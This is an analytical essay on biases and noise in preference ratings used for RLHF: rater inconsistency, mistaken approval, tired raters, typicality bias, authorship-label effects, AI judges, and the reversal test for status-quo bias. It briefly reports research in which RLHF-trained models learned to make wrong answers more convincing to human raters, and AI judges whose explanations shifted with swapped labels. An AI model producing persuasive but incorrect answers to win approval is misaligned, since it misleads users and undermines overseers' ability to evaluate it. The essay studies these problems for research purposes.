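In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference that depended on surface wording. But the whole group scored the first request 15 points higher on average, whereas the averages in the other two pairs barely differed. "Maximise power output" may sound like an operator's ordinary job to someone who doesn't know what suppressing a shutdown involves. If so, this rater misunderstood the second request, and a question about its consequences would have caught that. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so it would be worth asking some raters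 whether they agree.

In PRISM, 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same question, the same answer and the same model. The researchers sorted these by hand and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and 4 to measurement failures, such as the rater not reading the answer. They thought one reflected a real but unsettled view. In the best-known example, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. One rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers count this as a constructed preference because a reader could find the answer either balanced or evasive.

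The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference it might plausibly express. They classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries this way, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This split largely follows from the method, so it is weak evidence about which subjects people have views on.

There is also reason to doubt that these raters changed their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the scores as coming from separate occasions, but after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two answers from the same model side by side. Those two answers can be identical. An unmoved slider was stored as 50, so someone who gave one copy 100 and ignored the other would appear to have shifted by 50 points. Four of the nine repeated items the researchers describe include a score of exactly 50.

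Kirk and colleagues ran their own check on people who had scored identical text more than once. They also found 44 cases, but these differ from the other 44 because they mostly involved two related models giving the same answer and included pairs with little or no difference in score. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. These people could usually see both copies at once, so the figures measure how precisely they used the slider rather than how stable their views were over time. Neither set of cases shows how often PRISM raters would have changed their minds a week later.

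Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. One of their robustness checks, which found 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and a 55% inconsistency rate, suggests an explanation. Raters saw up to four answers to each opening question, so each conversation had up to six pairs, or about 48,000 in total. Most of the 43,933 are therefore probably different answers to the same question, which the task required raters to score differently.

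### Were the objections the unreliable part?

The PluriHarms data seem to count against dismissing refusals in a survey as mostly noise, because raters who gave higher harm scores tended to be more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

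The researchers also report that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results. Similarly, the 13 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6.

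Those corrections don't change the direction of the result. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured consistency by whether a rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, not by whether she gave the same answer twice. They divided the variation in her scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of her scores of the same size, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. But the requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who objects to anything that mentions self-harm would get a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a request about avoiding risks from a request for methods would get a higher one and look less reliable, despite judging more carefully.

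The ends of the scale may contribute too. For example, two raters might agree about the order of ten requests, but one might score everything 60 points lower wherever the scale allows it.

| | Five requests about weapons | Five requests about office life |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Lenient rater | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 |

On the weapons requests, the strict rater's ratio is 0.17 and the lenient rater's is 0.53. The strict rater looks three times as consistent only because the scale stops at 100. On the office requests the figures are reversed, because the lenient rater's scores cluster at 0. The effect cancels out if serious and mild themes are equally common, but it makes strict raters look more consistent if most themes are serious. Dividing by each rater's own variation corrects for people who score everything near 100,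 but not for this effect. The same effect may appear in the pairs of reworded requests, where raters agreed with themselves most often about Goldman Sachs, which nearly everyone scored close to 0.

Carelessness could also produce the pattern. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50. If careful raters average 65 on a set of requests, a person who answers a third of them at random will average about 60 and look less consistent and more lenient. On a set of mostly harmless requests, the same carelessness would make that person look stricter.

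So the result is a good reason not to assume that objections are noise, but only weak evidence that they were stable. A direct test would repeat identical requests on another day and compare how often people keep their high, middle and low scores.

Li and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the ratings reflect more than noise. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 of the requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. If people had been answering at random, their own answers wouldn't have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may come from habits in using the scale, such as always scoring high. Everyone also gave all 150 ratings in one session, so the result doesn't show whether their views were stable over time.

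Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics, personality measures and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency. Developers therefore can't avoid inconsistent answers by recruiting a particular kind of person, and have to check the answers raters give.

### Mistaken approval

Misunderstanding can lead people to approve of things they would otherwise reject. The rater who gave the reactor request a 0 was saying that a helpful answer would do no harm. In PRISM, one model's reply only repeated the user's message. That reply appears twice in the data, and a rater gave it 91 out of 100 on one of those occasions.

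It is harder to detect raters who understand an answer but are wrong to believe it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages. Training on human feedback made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the incentive remains wherever raters reward what convinces them. None of the checks described so far would detect this problem, because these raters could restate the answer and would probably approve it again. A developer can test for it by including answers that experts have already found to be wrong and counting how many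 raters accept them.

Raters can approve a behaviour because they misunderstood it, just as they can refuse it for that reason, so a developer has to check both groups. Suppose 60 of 100 raters refuse a new behaviour and 40 accept it, and a quarter of each group misread it. Dropping everyone who misread it leaves 45 refusals and 30 acceptances, which is still 60% against. Checking only those who refused leaves 45 refusals and 40 acceptances, or 53% against. The reward model would then learn a gap of 0.12 in favour of the current behaviour instead of 0.41, even though no rater had changed their mind. Dropping raters for inconsistency can also remove dissent along with the noise.

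### Tired and distressed raters

Working conditions may also affect how people answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out a way to audit preference data for shifts in raters' mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. The concern is that sustained strain, such as from reading accounts of abuse or self-harm for hours, could push many raters' preferences in the same direction.

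If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in a shifted state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward model then scores that kind of response about 0.12 higher. Training can magnify this gap, because it multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

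Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also give correlated ratings. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A quality check that looks for disagreement could miss the problem, since these raters would tend to agree with one another.

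The most direct of the proposal's five predictions is that the longer raters work with distressing content, the more they will prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. Testing this requires records that only the companies hold. If raters' choices stay the same over time after an auditor accounts for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The other four predictions concern the finished models, and outsiders could test some of them. For example, an affected model should be unusually quick to validate users in distress and slow to turn to advice, but behave normally on neutral questions.

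No results support this hypothesis yet, and the numbers above are illustrative. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare AI responses. But the hypothesis still affects how developers should run the repeat check. A rater who sees an item twice at the end of the same long shift may give the same answer both times because she is equally tired. It is better to schedule the repeat for the start of another session, after different material, and to record how long she had been working and what she had just read. Timestamps and the topics of recent items, which many companies already store, are enough for a first look.

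## Measuring the pull of the familiar in ratings

Checks of comprehension and consistency can't detect a settled habit. To find one, a developer has to vary how familiar the options are while holding their quality constant. Researchers have done this by comparing equally good answers that differ in how conventional their wording is, and by showing people the same text labelled as written by either a human or an AI.

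### Comparing equally correct answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, needed a number for how conventional a text is. They took it from a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on human ratings. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. Stock phrases get high probabilities and odd ones get low probabilities. Zhang and colleagues then split the reward for a response y to a prompt x into two parts and some noise:

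r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias and is zero if raters have none.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured probability by the average log-probability per token, so that long responses would not look improbable just for being long.

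The estimate of α was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. Based on the published figures, the two responses in a pair typically differed by about 0.6 in average log-probability. With a difference of that size, the response with the higher average won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

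Suppose the reply from the assistant that sent the shop's email also scores 0.6 higher for typicality than the reply that asked about the notice period. Typicality bias would then contribute 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.34, to the reward gap of 0.85 implied by the 70 votes. Without that bias, 62% of raters would still prefer the assistant that sent the email, so a bias of this size could enlarge the majority but couldn't create it.

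Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because they couldn't match these pairs on correctness, and better answers may be more probable anyway. The lowest figures, 52% to 56%, came from a dataset of human judgements about summaries. AI made some or all of the judgements in two of the four datasets.

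### How the bias narrows a model's output

Training can magnify typicality bias, as it can the effect of tired or distressed raters. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible trained model gives each response a probability proportional to:

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

When Zhang and colleagues put their split reward into this formula, the typicality part becomes another power of π_ref, so the two powers combine:

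π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours the ones that were already large. Suppose the shop's assistant has three equally good opening lines for the email, and the base model would use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 2, squaring these numbers and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. The trained model uses the first line far more often, although raters think it is no better than the others. In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

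The fitted α of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, because the two α's are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues estimated theirs from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. Without this conversion, and with β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7 and the formula would predict that the assistant uses the first line 97% of the time.

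| | γ | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.57 applied to the total by mistake | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Correct scale, responses of 5 tokens | 2.14 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Correct scale, responses of 100 tokens | 1.06 | 51.0% | 29.7% | 19.3% |

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the scale. But the HelpSteer estimate doesn't establish that typicality bias causes severe narrowing in long responses. The result also depends on β, and the value of 0.1 is only an illustration.

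Other research suggests that the loss of variety may have more than one cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traced it to training on preferences, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that some models lose most of their variety earlier, when they learn to imitate example answers. In their experiments, four models began with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data. Training them on enough human survey answers or human-written programs brought their variety close to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues point out that bias in preference data is a separate mechanism, and that collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it.

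Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety. So the trained models could still produce unusual answers, but this doesn't show that raters' typicality bias had made them rare.

### Typical text may also be better text

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, tone or completeness. Base models give low probabilities to garbled sentences and sudden changes of subject, and a rater who marks those down isn't being misled by familiarity. Suppose raters give clarity a weight w, and responses that are one unit higher in average log-probability are, on average, k units clearer. An analysis that leaves out clarity will then produce:

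estimated α = true α + w × k

If w × k is 0.57, the true α is zero. The HelpSteer result can't rule this out, because Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs only on correctness.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to separate the two explanations using pairs of stories by the same model for the same prompt, similar in length and quality but different in predictability. First they asked the model for improbable stories, but these were no less predictable than its ordinary ones. Then they made it choose unlikely words more often, which made the stories less predictable but also made them contradict themselves. In one, a map shows a river and the next line says the river is missing from it. Finally they picked out the model's naturally less predictable stories, but some of those made no sense either.

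The two researchers read eight pairs of stories from the last two methods without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In several cases the researchers were rejecting a story that didn't hold together, so what looks like typicality bias is partly a judgment about coherence. Eight pairs from one small model can't show that less predictable stories have to be less coherent, and a better writer might produce stories that are both surprising and coherent.

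In creative writing, the preference for familiar text may even be slightly reversed. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that among human-written continuations, less predictable text had slightly higher quality scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.07. A developer therefore shouldn't take an α estimated from factual answers and apply it to stories.

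The base model is also an imperfect guide to what a particular rater finds familiar. A nurse may read clinical phrases every day that are rare in the base model's training text. Matching responses on clarity and tone as well as correctness, using scores from people outside the main comparison, would give a better estimate of α. If α then fell sharply, much of the original estimate would have reflected a preference for better writing. If it barely changed, familiarity would be a more likely explanation.

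### Changing only the label

Label experiments avoid this problem because the text stays the same across conditions. In the blind condition, participants see no label. In the truthful condition, each text is labelled with its real source. In the false condition, AI text is labelled as human and human text as AI. Any difference in ratings between the truthful and false conditions must come from the labels.

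In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels |
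|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred the AI passages when they didn't know the source. Labels moved the share choosing those passages by 13.7 percentage points, from 47.8% with true labels to 61.5% with swapped ones. The calculation that separated merit from a pull towards the current option also works here. If v is the AI passages' advantage on merit and b is the pull towards whatever carries the human label, the log-odds of choosing the AI passages are v − b with true labels and v + b with swapped ones. Solving these gives v = 0.19 and b = 0.28. Without labels, this predicts that 54.7% would choose the AI passages, close to the 55.3% who did.

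Part of that pull may have come from Queneau's fame. The human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so some participants may have deferred to a famous author instead of avoiding a machine. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels and found much the same effect, but only with AI models as judges. The 13.7-point figure for human participants therefore still includes any effect of Queneau's reputation.

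In other experiments, the penalty for an AI label is usually small. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated creative writing an average of 6.2% lower when told that AI had written it or helped to write it. Presenting the AI as more human, or as a collaborator, didn't reliably reduce the penalty.

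*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable difference in ratings between stories labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or shown without an author. Its 254 participants each rated one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating was about 4% lower with the AI label (4.52 out of 7) than with the human one (4.72), but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Its results are therefore compatible with the Michigan result and also with no penalty at all.

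The average in their study also hid a difference between participants. Those with negative views of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while those with positive views made little or no distinction. A developer who reports only the average could wrongly conclude that labels don't matter and overlook the users to whom they matter a good deal.

A larger meta-analysis, with statistical output titled *Descriptive Statistics*, combines 440 estimates from 172 studies published up to 2023. It covers reactions to algorithms, assistants and robots as well as to AI-written text. The average penalty for AI was 0.21 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of the human version would be higher than one of the AI version about 56% of the time. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a penalty of 1.20 standard deviations to an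 advantage of 0.78.

The penalty was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. People's beliefs about AI showed no penalty in the later period, but their feelings and behaviour still did. Greater familiarity could explain the decline, but so could better AI, since objections to poor performance should fade as systems improve. Researchers may also have studied different kinds of systems and tasks in the later period.

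Some label experiments find no significant effect even with larger samples. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages labelled as written by an AI and those labelled as written by a human expert, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

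### What people assume without a label

People who rate unlabelled content still have beliefs about its source. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that an "AI-generated" label lowered the value people placed on short-form content, but a "human-made" label did not raise it compared with no label. Its explanation is that people assume a human made unlabelled content. If so, blind ratings measure how people respond to text they think a person wrote, which is a poor guide to how they will respond when an AI system shows it to them.

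The surrounding items also affect ratings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A rater who sees an AI label on every response may therefore react differently from one who sees it on half of them.

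Raters may also work out the source themselves. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 language-technology researchers to identify human-written text across nine languages. They were right 87.6% of the time on average. Ten annotators then said which texts they preferred in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They generally preferred the human text where people could nearly always identify it, as with Chinese essays, but where people often couldn't, they preferred the AI text in at least two thirds of cases.

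Wang and colleagues suggest that readers have a social or psychological bias towards other people's writing once they recognise it. But the researchers didn't change any labels, and the features that helped readers recognise the human texts may also have made those texts better. Annotators identified human writing partly by its specific names, numbers and cultural detail, and they complained that the AI essays were shallow. Readers could prefer the human essays for those reasons without caring who wrote them.

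Liking a response could also influence who a rater thinks wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to attribute unlabelled pictures they like to humans, whatever their true source. So a rater's guess about who wrote a response can't replace a label the developer assigns at random.

### When the source is a legitimate reason

Whether a label effect counts as a bias depends on whether the developer asked about the text alone. Who wrote a mathematical proof doesn't affect whether it is valid, and who made an argument doesn't affect whether it contains a logical fallacy. Yet *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of logical fallacies, more than they biased language models' judgements. Haverals and Martin also asked about the text alone, since who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it matches a style.

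A label can be useful evidence when checking is hard. Someone who can't follow a forty-page proof has good reason to consider the author's record. In the meta-analysis, the penalty was 0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, 0.23 when the two performed equally well, and 0.11 when the AI performed better, which was not clearly different from zero. More than 60% of the estimates had no information on relative performance, so many participants may have assumed that the AI was worse. They would then be objecting to its performance, though possibly on outdated grounds.

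This defence is weaker when people can check the text themselves. One of the styles in Haverals and Martin's experiment bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose the GPT-4 version, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human. The groups are small, but there is no sign that the human label made people overlook the broken rule.

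A condolence letter is different because the person who receives it may care less about the sentences than about whether a friend sat down and thought about her loss. If an AI wrote the letter, the label is true information about something she values, and she isn't making a mistake when she likes the letter less. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people estimated that the same story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI. Research on pictures also fits this view. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, found a moderate penalty for AI in judgements about meaning, and the preprint of the same work reports only small penalties in sensory and emotional responses.

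Knowing how much effort went into a letter can still bias people's judgement of the writing. It is reasonable to value a letter because a friend spent an evening on it, but odd to find its sentences clearer for that reason. A developer can test for this bias by asking some raters which letter is better written and others which they would rather receive, with origin labels assigned at random in both groups. If the label changes only which letter people want to receive, they probably value its origin. If it also changes their view of the writing, at least part of the effect is a bias.

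People who care whether a human or an AI wrote an answer don't always make that their main consideration. In a study by Wang and colleagues, annotators could almost perfectly identify the human answers to emotional questions from the Chinese website Zhihu, but three of four still preferred the AI answers. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies in which Myers and Everett compared moral advice from human and AI advisers. Across 2,604 participants, people trusted the AI less even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, such as harming a few people to help many.

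It can be reasonable to trust one adviser less than another even when both give the same advice, because trust is partly a prediction about the next piece of advice. Participants expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans, and even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future. Someone who rejects utilitarian reasoning and expects an AI to use it has a coherent reason for her distrust. Her prediction could be wrong, and a developer could test it by showing her the AI's advice on many other dilemmas. If she still trusted the AI less after finding that its advice fit her principles, the remaining distrust would need another explanation, such as a belief that a moral adviser should be someone who can be held accountable for the advice.

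### AI judges prefer familiar text too

Developers often use language models instead of people to judge responses, but this doesn't remove familiarity bias. UltraFeedback, one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, contains preferences from GPT-4, and the preferred response was the more probable one in 58% to 60% of pairs. In the two datasets with only human judgements, the figure ranged from 52% to 61%.

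Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges score text more generously than people do when the judge can easily predict the text. This may be why AI judges often favour their own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between how unpredictable an answer was and how strongly an AI judge preferred it. Predictability didn't explain everything, because the judge also favoured English answers over equally predictable Chinese ones.

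Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily create this tendency. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Both learned to write more predictable stories, but their preferences as judges barely changed. For the pairs of stories that differed most in predictability, the data rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points in the chance of choosing the more predictable one. The untrained OLMo-2 model already slightly preferred predictable stories, but Zephyr showed no such preference.

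In the same experiment, when the researchers asked which story was "more creative", one of the trained Zephyr models preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time, but when they asked which was better, every model usually chose the intact story. A developer who uses an AI judge to offset people's preference for conventional answers should first check that the judge can tell an unusual answer from nonsense.

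AI judges also react to labels. All 13 models in Haverals and Martin's experiment favoured the human label, by 34.3 points on average, and did so more strongly than people. Dataconomy's *New research finds AI prefers content from other AIs* (2025) reports that, without labels, some models tended to favour AI-written text when choosing between comparable products, papers or films. Hiding the source may therefore replace one bias with another.

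An AI judge's explanation does not reliably show whether a label influenced its judgement. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge the same passages with true and swapped labels and explain their choices. Swapping the labels often reversed the explanations as well. With the correct labels, models praised the phonetic spelling in the human translator's Cockney passage as a sign of commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, one model called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible".

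This bias is at least easy to test for in an AI judge. A person may remember a passage from the first viewing, but a developer can give a model the same pair of passages in two separate sessions, once with each set of labels, and count how often its choice changes. In Haverals and Martin's second experiment, the models switched to the other passage in 32.5% of 5,846 such comparisons.

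## Reversing the proposal

Suppose a developer proposes that an assistant disagree with its users more often, and most people say no. They may think it already disagrees too much, or they may dislike any change from what they are used to. The developer can test this by proposing that the assistant disagree less often. People who think it disagrees too much should welcome that proposal, whereas people who dislike any change should reject it too.

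Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed this idea in *The Reversal Test* for a debate in medical ethics. Some critics believed that a safe way of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, because people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether it would then be good to lower intelligence safely, and expected most of the critics to reject that too. But anyone who rejects both changes must think that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.

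A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that a person who thinks raising and lowering the quantity would both have bad overall consequences should explain why the present level is best. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias. The suspicion is strongest for small changes. Nobody needs a special reason to reject both an assistant that never disagrees and one that always does, because the best level could easily lie somewhere in between.

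One of Bostrom and Ord's examples is a report on medical technology by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council raised many doubts about longer lives, but said it would not want shorter ones and did not consider the present length ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both changes would be worse, it needs to give an argument for the present length.

Failing the test shifts the burden of argument to the person who rejects both changes, but it doesn't prove that she is biased, since she may have a good reason that she hasn't yet put into words. Bostrom and Ord go further at one point and infer that if people's considered judgements change after the test, bias must have affected the earlier ones. But people also change their minds because they have heard a new argument.

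### Four possible answers

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason for keeping the present level, and argue that none of them succeeds for intelligence.

Evolution may have already set a trait at its best level. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best, since natural selection would have worked against a worse one. The argument is weaker where circumstances have changed. For example, the extra energy a larger brain uses mattered more when food was scarce. Evolution may also have missed improvements that needed several mutations at once, and it favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they improve people's lives. A developer who has adjusted an assistant's rate of disagreement over years of testing could defend the current rate in a similar way, but similar doubts would apply. The developer may have tested an earlier model, or measured how long people kept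 chatting instead of how good the advice was.

The difficulty of switching may also outweigh the benefits. The United States might do well to keep its own units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a reason to keep people's height as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles all suit people's present size. But people only have to switch once, while the benefits of a better level continue. If an AI assistant's behaviour changed, users would mainly have to relearn when to rely on it, which probably wouldn't take long.

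A third answer is that the change is risky. Uncertainty alone does not justify this answer, because the results could also be better than expected. The objector needs a reason to think the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music.

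The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that people should benefit those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. This view gives no general reason to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive now could benefit from a cleverer next generation, which might find more cures for diseases. They add that hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so people who also don't want to become slightly more intelligent should explain why. A very large change is a harder case because it might turn someone into a different person, but children change about as much when they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them. This answer rarely matters for an AI assistant, since the same people use it before and after its behaviour changes.

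### The double reversal test

Weighing these costs and risks takes judgement, which status-quo bias could distort too. Bostrom and Ord therefore propose a second test, in which a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove the poison, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord say people should surely take the therapy.

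Many years later, the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. It would be absurd for them to add fresh poison to the water just to stay as they are. Leaving the water alone has the same consequences as using the therapy in a world that was never poisoned, so anyone who would leave it alone has a strong reason to favour the therapy in that world too.

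The test works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever happens if nobody acts. Normally doing nothing preserves the present level, but when the poison fades, people can keep that level only by acting. Their decision about whether to do so should already take account of risks and the drawbacks of change, so they can't easily cite those again to reject the therapy.

That answer could itself be biased towards doing nothing. This seems unlikely with the poison, since people have good reason to object to poisoning a reservoir, but more plausible with software. Suppose an assistant disagrees in 12 of every 100 conversations. A new model lowers this to 6, so the developer adds an instruction that brings it back to 12. A later model fixes the fault, and with the instruction still in place the rate rises to 18. People who would delete the instruction presumably prefer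 12, but people who would leave it may either think 18 is better or not care enough to delete a line of text. The double reversal test is therefore less informative when the change is easy to undo.

### A survey version

A developer can use the reversal test in a survey by asking different people about opposite changes. Suppose again that the assistant disagrees in 12 of every 100 conversations in which a user states a plan or an opinion. After seeing examples of these disagreements, one randomly chosen group says whether 18 would be better than 12, worse, or about the same. Another group answers the same question about 6. Each person should get only one of the questions, because someone who has just rejected an increase may guess the purpose of the next question and adjust her answer to look consistent.

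A majority can reject each change without a majority rejecting both. If 70% of one group reject the increase and 60% of the other reject the decrease, and the groups are alike, then between 30% and 60% of people would reject both. If half the population wants more disagreement and half wants less, each group will be evenly split even though nobody favours the present level. The results need explaining only if the two percentages add up to more than 100, because only then must some people reject both changes.

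The developer next applies the counterfactual test by varying which level people are told is current. It tells each of three new groups that an imaginary company's assistant now disagrees 6, 12 or 18 times in 100 conversations, with a different number for each group. A fourth group sees all three levels without being told which is current. Everyone then chooses the level they would want. The company is imaginary so that the developer doesn't tell real customers something false about their own assistant.

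| Favourite when 6 is current | Favourite when 12 is current | Favourite when 18 is current | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 18 | A pull towards whatever is current |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | A real optimum, or a shared belief in one |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | A one-directional objection to disagreement |

People who object to change in only one direction pass the reversal test easily. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. Sandel also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he objects to parental control rather than to change itself.

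Real answers will usually fall between these patterns. Suppose that m is the level people would favour on its merits, c is the level described as current, and w is the weight they give to its being current:

average favourite = (1 − w) × m + w × c

Suppose the average favourite is 10 among people told that 6 is current and 14 among people told that 18 is current. Raising the stated current value by 12 has then raised the average answer by 4, so w is one third and m is 12. As a check, the fourth group's average should also be about 12.

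The developer can add that the company picked its level at random, to discourage people from treating the label as evidence of quality. People also tend to choose the middle of three options, which could make 12 look like a real optimum. Some groups should therefore choose from 12, 18 and 24, where 12 is the lowest.

Random labels also avoid a problem with comparing people in different real circumstances. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper but less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. These figures suggest a strong pull towards the current arrangement,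 but as with the Harvard health plans, some customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as equipment bought to suit their service.

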